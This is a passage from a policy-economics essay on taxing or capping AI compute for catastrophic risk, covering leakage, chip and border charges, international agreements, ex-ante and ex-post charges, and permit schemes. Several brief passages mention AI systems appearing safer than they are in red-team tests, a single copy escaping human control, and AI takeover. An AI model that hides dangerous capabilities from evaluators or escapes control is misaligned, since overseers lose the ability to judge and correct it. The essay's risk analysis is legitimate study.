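Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers have approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to the electricity data centers use, and that Ohio and Utah have moved to limit their data center incentives or attach conditions to them. If companies keep building in Virginia, that would be only weak evidence that the 90% estimate is too high, because an electricity tax may be far smaller than a risk levy. For example, a tax of one cent a kilowatt-hour would add 1.4 cents to an hour of H100 time, less than 1/300 of the $5 levy.

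### Rivals who stay untaxed

Work can also move without any company relocating if customers switch to a developer that doesn't pay the tax. An article on Lawfare, a website on national-security law, describes how governments unsure of their access to American models turn to Chinese and open ones. Singapore's national model now builds on Alibaba's Qwen, and so does K2-Think in the Emirates. Those buyers feared losing access altogether, a much bigger worry than a higher price, but a steep tax on inference would also push some customers toward those models.

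AI work can also shift abroad through the chip market. When demand exceeds supply, a chip that an American developer decides not to buy goes to the next customer in line. If factories make ten million chips a year and the levy leads American developers to buy one million fewer, foreign developers may get a million more. Leakage is then total, at least until manufacturers cut production, even if no developer moves. Untaxed American users such as hospitals and weather services would take some of the chips, and export controls block some sales abroad. A levy on frontier training would therefore work better with export controls than without them.

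Rivals might slow down too, though. In Gan's model of three competing labs, when one lab adopts the pace that would be best for all three, the others slow part of the way because they are under less pressure to keep up. One lab's restraint still achieves much less than a rule that binds everyone, and under other assumptions about the prize, the rivals may not slow at all. The model also covers labs under a common government, whereas rival states may value leadership for military reasons that its commercial prize doesn't capture.

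Trailing developers also learn from leading ones. A May 2026 Lawfare article argues that AI knowledge spreads so quickly, through copying, distillation and reverse engineering, that racing ahead often speeds up competitors. If so, a levy that slows the leading American laboratories would also leave their rivals with less to learn from, and the leakage rate could even be negative for the most advanced systems. Negative leakage is plausible for a rival that trains on American models' answers, but much less so for one with its own research and plenty of chips.

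### What happened with carbon

Economists have debated leakage from carbon pricing for decades. A 2014 review by Frédéric Branger and Philippe Quirion found that economic models predicted leakage rates of 5% to 25%, with an average of 14%. In many of these models, much of the leakage occurs because taxed countries burn less coal and oil, which lowers fuel prices and leads other countries to burn more. Similarly, foreign developers might buy the chips that American developers give up.

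Studies of what companies actually did have mostly found less displacement. Helene Naegele and Aleksandar Zaklan found no sign in European manufacturing trade that the EU's carbon market had pushed production abroad. Antoine Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared multinational companies' emissions inside and outside Europe between 2007 and 2014 and also found no evidence of a shift. But permits were cheap for most of those years, and factories exposed to foreign competition received most of theirs free. Rahel Aichele and Gabriel Felbermayr did find a shift under the Kyoto Protocol. In countries that accepted targets, the carbon contained in imports from countries without targets rose by about 8%.

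Displacement was far greater in electricity. Several northeastern American states have limited emissions from their power plants since 2009 through the Regional Greenhouse Gas Initiative, while some neighbouring states on the same grid have not. Harrison Fell and Peter Maniloff estimated that higher emissions in the surrounding region offset about half of the participating states' reduction.

Power stations in the next state are a good comparison for inference, because customers can switch to a distant supplier without noticing. Training is more like steel and cement production, which also needs large, expensive sites. If foreign AI work were twice as dangerous as domestic work, a levy would keep 72% of its benefit at the 14% average leakage rate for carbon, but none at the power stations' rate of about one half.

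AI work could move to other jurisdictions faster than steelmaking has. A carbon price of €20 per tonne of CO2 adds perhaps €40 to the cost of a tonne of steel made from coal, before any free permits, which is well under a tenth of the steel's price. A levy of $3.50 per 10^18 FLOP is two and a half times the cost of the compute. Steelworks also last for decades, whereas an AI company replaces its chips every few years and can reconsider where to put them each time.

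### Charging where people use AI

One remedy is to charge the tax based on where the customer is, not where the computer is. Irwin and colleagues recommend this for their token tax, partly so that countries without data centers get some of the revenue. It also removes the tax advantage of moving inference abroad, because an American customer would owe the American tax even if a data center in Brazil ran the model. Faivre and Cen note that many governments outside the United States already tax foreign digital services by making the seller add the tax at checkout.

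A token tax applies to sales in the country, wherever the model was trained. If a developer moves a 10^27 FLOP training run to Brazil, its token tax doesn't change as a result. A foreign laboratory that sells nothing in the country doesn't pay the tax.

A government could partly fix this by requiring developers to pay a training charge as a condition of selling in its market. Suppose the levy on a run is $3.5 billion and half of the developer's sales are in the taxing country. The developer would owe $1.75 billion wherever it had trained the model. Some taxes already divide a multinational's profit this way, and the EU's AI Act applies to foreign companies that put models on the European market. A country with a large market has leverage, because a developer with $20 billion of sales there won't give them up to save $1.75 billion. But the developer would pay only half the cost of its risk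 unless other countries charged their own shares.

The form of the tax also affects how easily a company can avoid it without moving its work abroad. Irwin and colleagues warn that multinational companies transfer ownership of digital assets to affiliates in low-tax countries. Companies could use such transfers to avoid a tax on a model's profits more easily than a tax on FLOP, since the chips have a physical location. Faivre and Cen point out that a large company could avoid a tax on purchases of data center time by building its own data center, and they suggest also charging for each unit of internal use.

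### Border charges

A border charge applies the domestic tax to imports, so foreign producers gain nothing from being outside the taxing jurisdiction. The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism does this for steel, iron, aluminium, cement, fertiliser, hydrogen and electricity. Importers began reporting the emissions from producing these goods in October 2023 and have owed money on those emissions since January 1, 2026.

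Almost nothing is known yet about how the EU's carbon border charge affects leakage. Under rules adopted in 2025, the certificates that importers need for 2026 go on sale only in February 2027, so no importer had bought one by December 2026. The charge also starts small, because the EU is phasing it in as European factories lose their free permits. Suppose a foreign steelworks emits two tonnes of carbon dioxide per tonne of steel, the European benchmark is 1.4 tonnes, and a permit costs €75. In 2026, the importer can deduct 97.5% of the benchmark from those emissions, so it owes about €48 per tonne of steel. In 2034, with no deduction, it would owe €150.

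Under the European scheme, an importer that can't supply verified emissions figures must use official default values, plus a mark-up that for most goods rises from 10% in 2026 to 30% in 2028. This gives cleaner producers a reason to disclose their actual emissions. A country with an AI border charge could likewise presume that any advanced foreign model took, say, 10^28 FLOP to train, and charge on that basis until the developer produced its data center records.

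Checking those records would be harder than checking a steelworks. An inspector can visit the furnace, measure its fuel and weigh the steel, but can't tell from a chatbot's answer how much compute went into the model. The company, and perhaps the government, holding the records would have strong reason to understate them. A developer could also declare a small model and answer hard questions with a larger one. In addition, the steel charge applies only when a product crosses the border, and a model could cause a catastrophe without crossing it.

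A tax on foreign AI services could conflict with the promise not to put customs duties on electronic transmissions, which World Trade Organization members have repeatedly renewed since 1998. A tax applied equally to domestic and foreign models, like an ordinary sales tax, would be easier to defend legally than one that looks like a tariff.

### Charges on chips

Governments can charge for compute more easily before the chips leave the companies that design and make them. American companies design most of the advanced AI chips sold outside China. If the US government charged these designers for every chip, wherever it was sold, a developer would save nothing by building in Brazil. The levy would cover the whole market for those chips without new laws in other countries.

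The United States already taxes some AI chips, but for other reasons. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25% of the proceeds. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, so in January 2026 the administration instead put a 25% import tariff on a narrow group of advanced chips, which pass through the United States on their way from factories in Taiwan to China. It exempted chips for American data centers and several other uses. Ramzanali also lists a chip tariff or export fee as an option.

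This arrangement only partly works as a risk levy. It discourages leakage by raising the price of computing in a rival country, but it doesn't apply to the largest training runs in the world. The charge is also small, since 25% of the price of a $30,000 chip is $7,500, compared with about $177,000 for the $3.50 levy collected at sale.

A charge that large would encourage chip smuggling, because the more the levy adds to the legal price, the more a smuggler can earn on each chip. Smugglers already move many chips to evade export controls. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, put the number of AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a central estimate of 140,000. If 140,000 H100s were in one place, they could complete the 10^27 FLOP run in about seven months. But smuggled chips are scattered among many buyers, and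 a hidden cluster of that size would be hard to power and repair.

A $177,000 tax on each American chip would also help Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei, which wouldn't owe it. Their chips are worse, but a buyer would choose an untaxed chip that does a third of the work over a $30,000 American chip that carries the tax. A tax of a few thousand dollars a chip would avoid most of these problems, but it would do little to discourage a dangerous training run.

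### An agreement between the main AI states

If the United States and China both charged the levy, they would prevent most of the leakage. In Epoch AI's 2025 data on large AI clusters, about three-quarters of the computing power was in the United States and 15% was in China. The rest of the world has much less spare electricity and fewer chips, and it gets most of those chips from the same few suppliers. The two countries wouldn't need identical rates, because developers won't move a training run if moving it costs more than they would save in tax.

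A few signs suggest that the subject is open for discussion. *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), from GCSP, a security-policy centre in Geneva, finds that the major powers are beginning to agree about the most catastrophic dangers. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, wants Washington to use its existing talks with Beijing to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying them. It reports that more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government in July 2026 to prepare for "pacing" automated AI research through international coordination.

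None of this is close to a tax. Even in the United States, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence provides for safety controls and audits but sets no penalties and no limit on speed, as Gan notes. Six leading AI and chip companies signed the accord on September 29, 2026.

Sceptics object that a levy would be hard to enforce internationally. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a Virginia think tank, argues that China has a long record of taking the benefits of trade agreements while avoiding the obligations, and that AI rules would therefore hold back the United States more than China. A levy is especially open to cheating because a government can collect the tax from its laboratories and return the money as a subsidy. Inspectors could confirm every tax payment and still misjudge how much the laboratories paid after subsidies.

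An agreement would therefore have to verify compute as well as tax receipts. That is feasible for the largest runs. A site with 100,000 chips needs as much power as a small city, and its cooling equipment is visible in satellite images. Ten sites with 10,000 chips each are harder to find, and inspectors can't distinguish a frontier training run from a large search engine using satellite images or electricity readings. They would need access to chip counts and workload records, which both countries regard as secrets. With that access, the two governments could also agree on a simple limit on compute.

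### Losing the lead or setting an example

The strategic argument against acting alone is that k may be very large. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) calls it essential that the United States and its allies stay ahead of the Chinese Communist Party, because AI may soon let a government repress people on a new scale and change the balance of power among nations. Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion because it would be one of the largest payers of a levy, but many people without that interest agree. If a careless or hostile state builds the most powerful system first, even a small leakage rate could cause more harm than the levy prevents.

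Whether a compute tax would put American developers behind their foreign rivals depends on the size of their lead. With a two-year lead, they could lose six months to a tax that halved their compute and still be well ahead, but with a four-month lead they would fall behind unless their rivals also slowed. A government unsure of the lead could start with a low rate and keep its limits on chip exports, which slow those rivals directly.

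China's experience suggests that regulating AI doesn't necessarily ruin a country's competitive position. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that China began regulating AI seriously in 2021 and generative AI in 2023, and still narrowed the gap with the United States. Carnegie doesn't credit the rules for that progress. The rules also dealt mainly with political content, so they are weak evidence of what would happen if a government made training several times as expensive.

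*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) rejects the idea that national security requires a country to drop its restraints, arguing that this leaves governments blind to dangers that spread across borders anyway. But a shared danger can also encourage racing. According to UChicago News's account of a study by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a laboratory or country that stays out of the race will still suffer if someone else causes a catastrophe, so it may decide that it might as well compete.

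Whether self-interest leads to restraint depends largely on how bad each government thinks the disaster would be. China has about 17% of the world's people. Suppose slowing down would cost it $2 billion and remove a 1-in-100,000 chance of a disaster. If the disaster would do $5 trillion of damage, spread evenly across the world's people, China's expected benefit is about $8.5 million, and it would rather let others slow down. If the disaster is extinction, and each life is valued at $1 million, China's expected benefit is $14 billion, and it should slow down even if nobody else does. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

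Sunstein thinks that acting first may bring an agreement closer. He believes that domestic rules on greenhouse gases have encouraged other countries to act, although holding back could in theory preserve something to bargain with. The European border charge gives this view some support. It deducts any carbon price that a producer has already paid at home, so a foreign government can keep the money by charging its own carbon price. China extended its carbon market to steel, cement and aluminium in 2025, and Turkey passed a law to create one the same year, though both also had other reasons.

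In a comment on Sunstein's essay, Matt Reardon objected that AI is unlike emissions because many people expect AI to be winner-take-all once capabilities pass a certain point. A country that cuts its emissions first loses a little money, and its neighbours can join ten years later. If Reardon is right, a country that slows AI development first may not be able to wait that long for others to join.

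As a compromise, a country could put both the rate for acting alone and the rate for acting together into one law. The tax would start at $1.40 per 10^18 FLOP and rise to $3.50 when the other main AI state adopts a levy that inspectors can verify. The country's developers would face a modest cost until then, and the other state would know that joining would more than double the tax on its strongest competitors.

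## Taxation when developers and regulators disagree about the danger

A government has to base a levy on its own estimate of the danger, which the developer may think is far too high. Suppose releasing a model is worth $10 billion to its developer, and the model is either harmless or will do $40 billion of damage to other people. The government puts the chance of damage at 50% and so expects $20 billion of harm, while the developer puts it at 5% and expects $2 billion.

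With an ex-post charge, the government would bill the developer for whatever damage the model does. The developer expects to pay $2 billion and still make a net gain of $8 billion, so it releases the model. If the government instead charges $20 billion before the release, an ex-ante charge, the developer loses $10 billion by going ahead, however safe it thinks the model is.

The developer in this example could afford the $40 billion, but the ex-post charge fails because the developer doesn't expect to have to pay it. Officials could try to offset the developer's optimism by charging ten times the damage, since a 5% chance of paying $400 billion also has an expected cost of $20 billion. But they would have to know that the developer put the risk at 5%, and no charge would deter a developer that was certain its model was safe.

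### A model with a trial release

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, model this disagreement over two periods. In the first period, a developer with a finished AI system can sell it to everyone or only to a small group. A larger group is more likely to reveal how harmful the system is. In the second period, the developer either sells the system to everyone or withdraws it. Harm to the public rises in proportion to the number of users. The developer is at least as optimistic as society, and neither changes its view after hearing the other's.

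To extend the opening example in the same way, suppose the $10 billion of value and the possible $40 billion of damage apply to each period in which everyone uses the model, and both periods count equally. Suppose also that a trial's chance of revealing the truth is the square root of the share of customers who take part. A trial with 1% of customers then has a 10% chance of revealing the truth, and one with 25% has a 50% chance.

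Without evidence that the model is harmless, it stays off the market. By society's estimate, learning whether it is harmless is worth $5 billion, because half the time it proves harmless and earns $10 billion in the second period. The best trial includes 6.25% of customers and causes expected net harm of $0.625 billion. It has a 25% chance of giving an answer, so its expected benefit before subtracting that harm is $1.25 billion.

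Without regulation, this developer would skip the trial and sell to everyone at once, because the damage falls on other people. Guerreiro and colleagues find that a developer tests for public harm only if it would suffer enough of that harm itself. They cite Project Glasswing, under which Anthropic restricted the release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026, as an example of voluntary restraint. We can't infer from one company's decision whether developers would choose trials of the right size.

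### Charging after the harm

If the developer and society agree about the risk, an ex-post charge equal to the damage leads to the right decisions on both the trial and the release. It also asks little of officials, who count the damage afterwards and never need to estimate a probability. When the two sides disagree,

developer's expected gain = society's expected gain + (harm society expects − harm the developer expects)

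In the example, that is −10 + (20 − 2), or $8 billion, so the developer goes ahead with a release that society expects to lose $10 billion on.

The ex-post charge relies on the developer's estimate and the ex-ante charge relies on the government's, so the choice between them depends on who is more likely to be right. If the developer's engineers have good evidence for their 5%, the ex-post charge allows a release worth $8 billion after harm, and the ex-ante charge stops it. Guerreiro and colleagues accept that ex-post charges do well when developers know much more than regulators and the two sides don't disagree much. But they point out that officials may be unable to trace damage to a particular model. (A company too poor to pay would weaken the ex-post charge further.)

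### Correcting an advance charge for beliefs

Even an ex-ante charge may need adjusting for what the developer believes. In simplified form, and with both periods counting equally, the correct charge in Guerreiro and colleagues' model is

charge = H + (O<sub>s</sub> − O<sub>d</sub>) + p × (L<sub>d</sub> − L<sub>s</sub>)

- H is the harm to other people that society expects.
- O is the developer's own loss from the harm, as society (s) or the developer (d) estimates it.
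- p is the chance that a trial gives an answer, and L is what each side thinks the answer is worth. This last part applies only to first-period sales.

The correction for the developer's own losses matters when a release is nearly worthwhile. Suppose a model is worth $10 billion, society expects it to do $9 billion of harm to others, and the developer would lose $4 billion of its own property if the model proved dangerous. Weighted by its probability, that loss is $2 billion by society's estimate and $0.2 billion by the developer's. Society therefore expects $11 billion of total harm, so the model should not be released. If the developer is charged only $9 billion, it still expects to gain $0.8 billion from the release. Adding the $1.8 billion difference between the two estimates to the charge turns that gain into a $1 billion loss.

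The correction for learning is needed because an optimistic developer expects good news from a trial. In the main example, the developer thinks there is a 95% chance that an answer will clear the model, so it values the answer at $9.5 billion instead of $5 billion. If the charge reflected only expected harm, the developer would run the trial on 22.6% of its customers, almost four times the right share of 6.25%. To reduce the trial to the right size, the government would have to add $1.1 billion to the $1.25 billion charge on a trial of that size.

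To calculate either correction, officials need to know what the developer believes. If they ask, an optimistic developer can lower its tax bill by pretending to be worried, and it can avoid both corrections by claiming to put the chance at 50%.

Disagreement alone doesn't defeat an ex-ante tax. If the developer bears none of the harm and nobody learns anything from the release, both corrections in the formula are zero and the charge is H. In the opening example, a charge of $20 billion deters any developer that expects to earn $10 billion, whatever it believes about the danger.

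### One rate for several developers

A tax can also easily produce the right decision in the second period. Once officials have the results of the trial, they can charge nothing for a model that is worth having and take all the revenue from one that isn't. The size of the trial is harder to get right. Suppose one developer puts the chance of damage at 5% and another agrees with society's estimate of 50%.

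| First-period charge for a full release | Trial by the 5% developer | Trial by the 50% developer |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | 22.6% of customers | 6.25% of customers |
| $29 billion | 6.25% of customers | 1.7% of customers |

No single rate makes both of them choose 6.25%. Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that the best tax is set for the average developer and generally doesn't achieve the best outcome.

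This result applies to a tax with a single rate per copy sold. In an appendix, Guerreiro and colleagues describe a different tax that reaches the best outcome. A developer owes nothing if it runs a trial of exactly the right size, and at least all its revenue otherwise. But this tax is effectively a legal limit on sales.

### Limited release followed by approval

Guerreiro and colleagues prefer to impose the limit openly. If the expected benefits of a system exceed its expected harm, the regulator lets the developer sell it to everyone. Otherwise the regulator caps the number of users in the first period, then uses what it learns from this trial to approve the system or order its withdrawal. Every developer in the model wants to sell to at least as many people as the regulator would allow, so they all sell up to the cap, and the regulator doesn't need to know what they believe about the danger.

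Britain's Financial Conduct Authority set a precedent in 2015 when it introduced "regulatory sandboxes", in which firms try out financial products on a limited number of customers. More than 50 regulators have adopted the approach, and American and German transport authorities have similar programs for self-driving cars.

To set the 6.25% cap, officials still need to know how much the AI model is worth, how much harm to expect and how quickly a trial gives an answer. A cap also can't make a developer run a larger trial if the developer is more worried than the regulator. The economic model rules out this case, but it may occur in practice, since some people at AI companies have publicly given alarming estimates of the danger.

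An earlier version of the paper, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023), reached nearly the opposite conclusion. There, the developer also chooses how novel a system to build, and the harm from more novel systems is more uncertain. If regulators only approve or reject systems, developers build ones that are too risky. Suppose a cautious design is worth $9 billion and does $1 billion of expected harm, while a bold one is worth $10 billion and does $6 billion. A regulator who weighs benefits against harm would approve either, and the developer would pick the bold one because it earns more. Society would be better off with the cautious one, which has a net benefit of $8 billion rather than $4 billion.

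Making the developer pay for the harm corrects this, and in the 2023 version full liability produces the best outcome. If developers can't pay for all the damage, compulsory testing combined with liability comes close, provided tests are cheap. But that version assumes everyone agrees about the risks. An upfront charge equal to each design's expected harm would favour the cautious design even if the developer were optimistic about the risks.

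### Whether a trial can reveal a catastrophe

The approval policy works only if a trial reveals the danger and the developer can undo the release. A customer-service agent that gives bad advice meets both conditions, because customers complain and the company can switch it off.

Officials would learn little from a small trial of a model that might help someone build a biological weapon. Suppose a dangerous model leads to one serious attack a year for every 100 million users. A one-year trial with 100,000 users would then have a 0.1% chance of producing an attack. If officials start with a 50% chance that the model is dangerous and see no attack, they should lower that estimate only to 49.975%. They would probably learn even less, because the developer would choose customers it trusted.

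Experts who try to misuse the AI model would learn more, and faster. Guerreiro and colleagues mention this practice, called red-teaming, but leave it out of their economic model for simplicity. It may be the only kind of trial that makes sense for the gravest risks, although an AI model can appear safer than it is in these tests too.

Their model also assumes that a trial with 6% of the users does 6% of the harm, but one copy is enough for a system to escape human control. If the trial in the example carried all $20 billion of the expected harm, for a 25% chance of an answer worth $5 billion, the regulator should forbid it. A rule about releases also does nothing about the danger during training and internal use.

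Whether a developer can undo a release depends partly on its form. A company that runs a model on its own chips can shut it down, but it can't recall weights that people have already downloaded. Gans shows that a partial release can still be worthwhile when nobody who adopts a technology can give it up. Take the earlier two-period example, where the benefit was 1 and the possible damage 4 in each period, but suppose the chance of harm is 20% instead of 30% and the chance of detecting it equals the share of people who adopt. If everyone adopts at once, the expected gain is 0.38. If about 68% adopt and the rest wait to see whether harm is detected, the expected gain is 0.43, because those who waited can stay out if it is. But this result depends on the damage growing with the number of adopters, and people can't escape a global catastrophe by not adopting.

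For releases that nobody can undo, Guerreiro and colleagues replace the two stages with one rule that allows a release only if its value at least covers the expected harm. Nothing learned later can change the decision, so the tax formula no longer includes a correction for learning. It still corrects for the developer's own losses, but in their model a developer suffers at most as much as one household, so with millions of households this correction is negligible. A real company could lose far more. Officials could then add its whole expected loss to the charge, though this would stop a few releases that were barely worth having.

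An ex-ante charge then leads to almost the same decisions as an approval rule. For the worst disasters, disagreement between developers and regulators is a strong argument against ex-post charges, but it gives little reason to prefer approval to an ex-ante charge. However, the tax in the model is matched to each system's expected harm, which a flat charge per FLOP would not be.

### Gans on liability and taxes

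In *Regulating the Direction of Innovation*, Gans (2024) favours liability, an ex-post charge, over advance restrictions in many cases. Guerreiro and colleagues cite the same paper, published in the *Journal of Public Economics* in 2025, for the finding that unrestricted ex-ante taxes reach the best outcome. The paper contains both results, which differ because they rest on different assumptions about what the government may tax.

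Gans's model has two competing technologies. Firms choose which to use, scientists choose which to improve, and people discover a technology's harm only by using it. If suppliers pay a tax equal to expected harm, including harm not yet proven, firms choose correctly, and so do scientists under a particular assumption about how research succeeds. Gans then adds the practical limits that the government may tax only proven harm and that nobody can owe more in damages than the technology was worth. Under those limits, liability does at least as well as a tax, which does at least as well as a ban on use, which does better than a ban on research.

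For example, suppose technology A is worth $20 million to a firm and is certain to do $12 million of harm. Technology B is worth $10 million and has a 40% chance of doing the same harm. Society does better with A, which is worth $8 million after subtracting the harm, than with B, which is worth $5.2 million on average.

| Policy | Firm's gain from A | Firm's gain from B | Firm's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
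| Tax on all expected harm | $8 million | $5.2 million | A |
| Tax on proven harm only | $8 million | $10 million | B |
| Liability up to the technology's value | $8 million | $6 million | A |
| The same liability, but the firm thinks B's risk is 5% | $8 million | $9.5 million | B |

The tax on proven harm fails because it makes B look free of risk. Liability works better because the firm knows it may have to pay for B's harm later. But in the last row, the firm is an optimist and liability fails too. Gans's ranking depends on firms and the regulator sharing an estimate of the risk, while Guerreiro and colleagues' 2026 ranking depends on their disagreeing.

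The tax that Gans ranks below liability applies only to proven harm. A levy on catastrophic risk has to charge for harm that nobody has proved, because proof would come too late, so Gans's result for unrestricted taxes is the relevant one. Politics could still impose the same limit, since legislators may refuse to tax a disaster that has never happened.

The case for a ban also depends on the size of the harm. Gans mostly considers harm that a sufficiently advanced technology can outweigh, as A does. If the harm exceeds anything the technology could be worth, it is never right to use the technology once people know it is harmful. Gans says this strengthens the case for a ban.

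### Whose estimate counts

Guerreiro and colleagues judge every policy by society's estimate of the risk. Stopping the release in the opening example saves $10 billion by that estimate but loses $8 billion by the developer's. Their model can't show which estimate is right, because the disagreement is one of its assumptions.

Developers and regulators both have motives to misjudge the danger. A developer profits from releasing its system, so it has a motive to believe the system is safe, which is a reason to trust the regulator more. Officials have a motive to be too cautious, because voters will blame them for a disaster but will rarely notice a useful product that never reached the market. The developer has also worked with the system for months, which is a reason to trust its estimate. "Society" has no single estimate of the danger, so a government could raise or lower its levy enormously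 by choosing between the concerned and the sceptical forecasters described earlier.

A policy is easier to defend if it does well by both estimates. Counting harm to the public and the developer's revenue, the 6.25% trial gains about $0.6 billion over an outright ban by society's estimate and $2.9 billion by the developer's. If a single copy could cause all the damage, the same trial would lose about $18 billion by society's estimate but still gain $1 billion by the developer's, so the government would have to choose which estimate to believe.

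## Caps, permits, liability and insurance compared with a tax

Once a government has estimated the danger, it can charge developers for compute or limit how much they use. If officials knew exactly what compute was worth to developers, the two policies would have the same effect. Officials could work out how much compute developers would use under a tax of $4 billion per 10^27 FLOP, and set a cap at that amount instead. The policies differ when officials misjudge what compute is worth to developers, because a tax fixes the price and lets the amount vary, while a cap fixes the amount.

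### Prices against quantities

Martin Weitzman, the economist behind the dismal theorem, worked out in 1974 which of the two mistakes costs more. Applied to compute, the result is

advantage of a tax over a cap = σ² × (b − d) ÷ (2 × b²)

- σ² is the variance of the officials' error about what compute is worth to developers.
- b is how fast the value of one more unit falls as developers use more.
- d is how fast the harm from one more unit rises.

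A tax is better than a cap if the value of extra compute falls faster than its harm rises, and a cap is better if the harm rises faster. A larger error increases the difference between them but doesn't change which is better.

Suppose a unit is 10^27 FLOP, and officials expect one more unit to be worth 10 − q billion dollars to developers who have already used q units. The true value is $1 billion higher or lower. Officials aim for six units, because at that point they expect another unit to be worth $4 billion and to do $4 billion of harm. They can charge $4 billion a unit or cap the total at six. The table shows what happens when the value is higher than expected.

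| | Harm stays at $4 billion a unit | Harm rises by $3 billion with each unit |
|---|---|---|
| Best amount | 7 units | 6.25 units |
| Amount under the tax | 7 units | 7 units |
| Amount under the cap | 6 units | 6 units |
| Loss from the tax | None | $1.125 billion |
| Loss from the cap | $0.5 billion | $0.125 billion |

Suppose compute turns out to be worth more than expected. If each unit of compute does the same harm, the tax is exactly right, because developers should use more compute when it is worth more. If harm rises steeply, the tax lets them use a seventh unit, and by the end of that unit additional compute does harm at a rate of $7 billion per unit. The losses are the same when compute is worth less than expected.

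The formula doesn't include errors about the harm. If experts have overestimated the danger, the tax and the cap are both too strict by the same amount on average. Robert Stavins pointed out in 1996 that this changes if harm and value move together. Suppose a new training method makes each unit worth $1 billion more and raises the harm from each unit from $4 billion to $5 billion. The best amount is still six units, which is what the cap allows, but developers use seven under the old tax. AI seems especially prone to this problem, because an advance that makes compute more profitable often makes the models more dangerous too.

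### Whether the danger rises steeply

The usual argument for a cap is that AI risk jumps once training compute passes some threshold. If tests showed that models trained with more than six units of compute could escape human control and smaller ones couldn't, a tax that let a developer reach seven would be a terrible policy.

Officials don't know where the cliff is, though, and that uncertainty flattens the curve of expected harm. In the earlier example of a threshold hidden somewhere in nine steps, every step carried the same $5.6 billion of expected harm. A flat curve favours a tax. The curve becomes steep only when there is evidence that the cliff is close, and then the case for a cap is strong.

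A mistaken cap can be very costly because demand for compute is hard to predict. If officials expect demand to triple each year, as OpenAI's spending on compute has, they will allow nine times today's amount in two years. But if demand quadruples each year, as Anthropic's spending has, developers will want sixteen times today's amount. The loss grows with the square of the error. In the constant-harm example, the cap loses $0.5 billion if compute is worth $1 billion a unit more than officials expected, and $12.5 billion if it is worth $5 billion a unit more. In the steep example, the $5 billion error costs about $3 billion under the cap and $28 billion under the tax.

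Weitzman's comparison is also about total amounts. A cap on total compute wouldn't stop one developer from buying the whole allowance and training a single enormous model. If the danger depends on the size of the largest run, the law needs a non-tradable limit on the size of each run.

### A cap with a price ceiling and a price floor

Marc Roberts and Michael Spence showed in 1976 that a government can combine tradable permits with a tax. It issues a fixed number of permits, charges companies a high set price for each unit beyond what their permits cover, and pays them a lower set price for unused permits. The market price of a permit then stays between those two prices.

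Suppose each additional unit does $1 billion more harm than the last and is worth $1 billion less, and officials may be wrong about the value of a unit by $2 billion in either direction. A tax of $4 billion per unit and a six-unit cap are then equally bad, and each loses $1 billion compared with the best outcome. If the government instead issues six units of permits, sells extra ones at $5 billion each and buys back unused ones at $3 billion each, developers use the best amount in both cases, which is seven units when demand is high and five when it is low. The match is perfect only because the example has two levels of demand, but in general the mixed scheme does at least as well as the better of the tax and the cap.

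Under a price ceiling, any developer with enough money can exceed the cap. Allowing this is sensible when the extra compute goes to many moderate runs, but reckless if officials have good evidence that one larger run would pass a dangerous threshold.

### Tradable compute permits

The most developed proposal for permits aimed at AI risk is Christoph's *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*, published on the World Economic Forum's website in February 2026. It suggests that a regulator decide which training runs are "high-stakes", based on their compute and signs of capability, and cap the total compute for those runs in each period. Developers would buy permits at auction and could trade them. Random audits and rising penalties would make cheating cost more than complying, and the auction money could help poorer countries pay for their own auditors.

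Independent evaluators would also set a risk multiplier for each developer. Suppose permits trade at $3.50 per 10^18 FLOP. A developer with strong safeguards and a multiplier of 0.5 would pay $1.75 billion for a run of 10^27 FLOP, while a careless one with a multiplier of 2 would pay $7 billion. The $5.25 billion difference would more than cover the $2 billion of precautions in the earlier example.

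With the multiplier, the government caps compute weighted by its estimated danger, not compute itself. If every developer's multiplier fell from 1 to 0.5, the same permits would cover twice as much compute. Total danger wouldn't rise if each FLOP really were half as dangerous, but it would double if developers had only learned to pass the evaluations. Evaluators also can't test a model before it exists, so the multiplier for a new training run would have to depend on the developer's previous model, its security and its plans.

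Christoph concedes that "compute is not harm" and leaves several problems open, including which runs count as high-stakes, how to stop developers from splitting a run into smaller ones, and how to keep the monitoring from becoming a tool for government surveillance. The proposal gives no figures for the cap or the multipliers.

The threshold for a permit may be hard to choose. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese AI news outlet 机器之心, reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 FLOP per training run, often far less. A permit system that used California's threshold of 10^26 FLOP would therefore have missed most of them.

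*AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) proposes a similarly named scheme for a different purpose, which is to make AI more efficient, reduce its emissions and help academics and small companies compete. Companies would receive free allowances for inference, while training would be exempt because Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap on all FLOP would damage research. A company's allowance would grow with the FLOPs it uses, so the scheme is closer to an efficiency standard than to a fixed limit. As a way to address catastrophic risk, it would leave out the largest training runs and do little to limit total compute.

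### Limits on research and on capability

A government could instead cap the compute that developers use to make AI more capable. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies publish how they divide their compute and that independent auditors check the figures. In their example, a company uses 64% of its compute for capability research before the cap. They estimate that a 15% cap on that share, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, by about a year. They don't think that is enough to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to prepare stronger rules.

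The delay is short partly because the cap limits capability research as a share of a company's compute. If a company cut that share from 64% to 15% while its total compute quadrupled each year, it would be back to doing as much capability research as before in just over a year. Companies would also want to relabel capability research, as they would under a tax credit for safety work.

A deployment lag would let developers use only older models, or models no more capable than those, for AI research. *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags* (elifland and romeo, 2026) tentatively concludes that compute caps are about as good as lags or slightly better, and that using both would be best if it were politically feasible.

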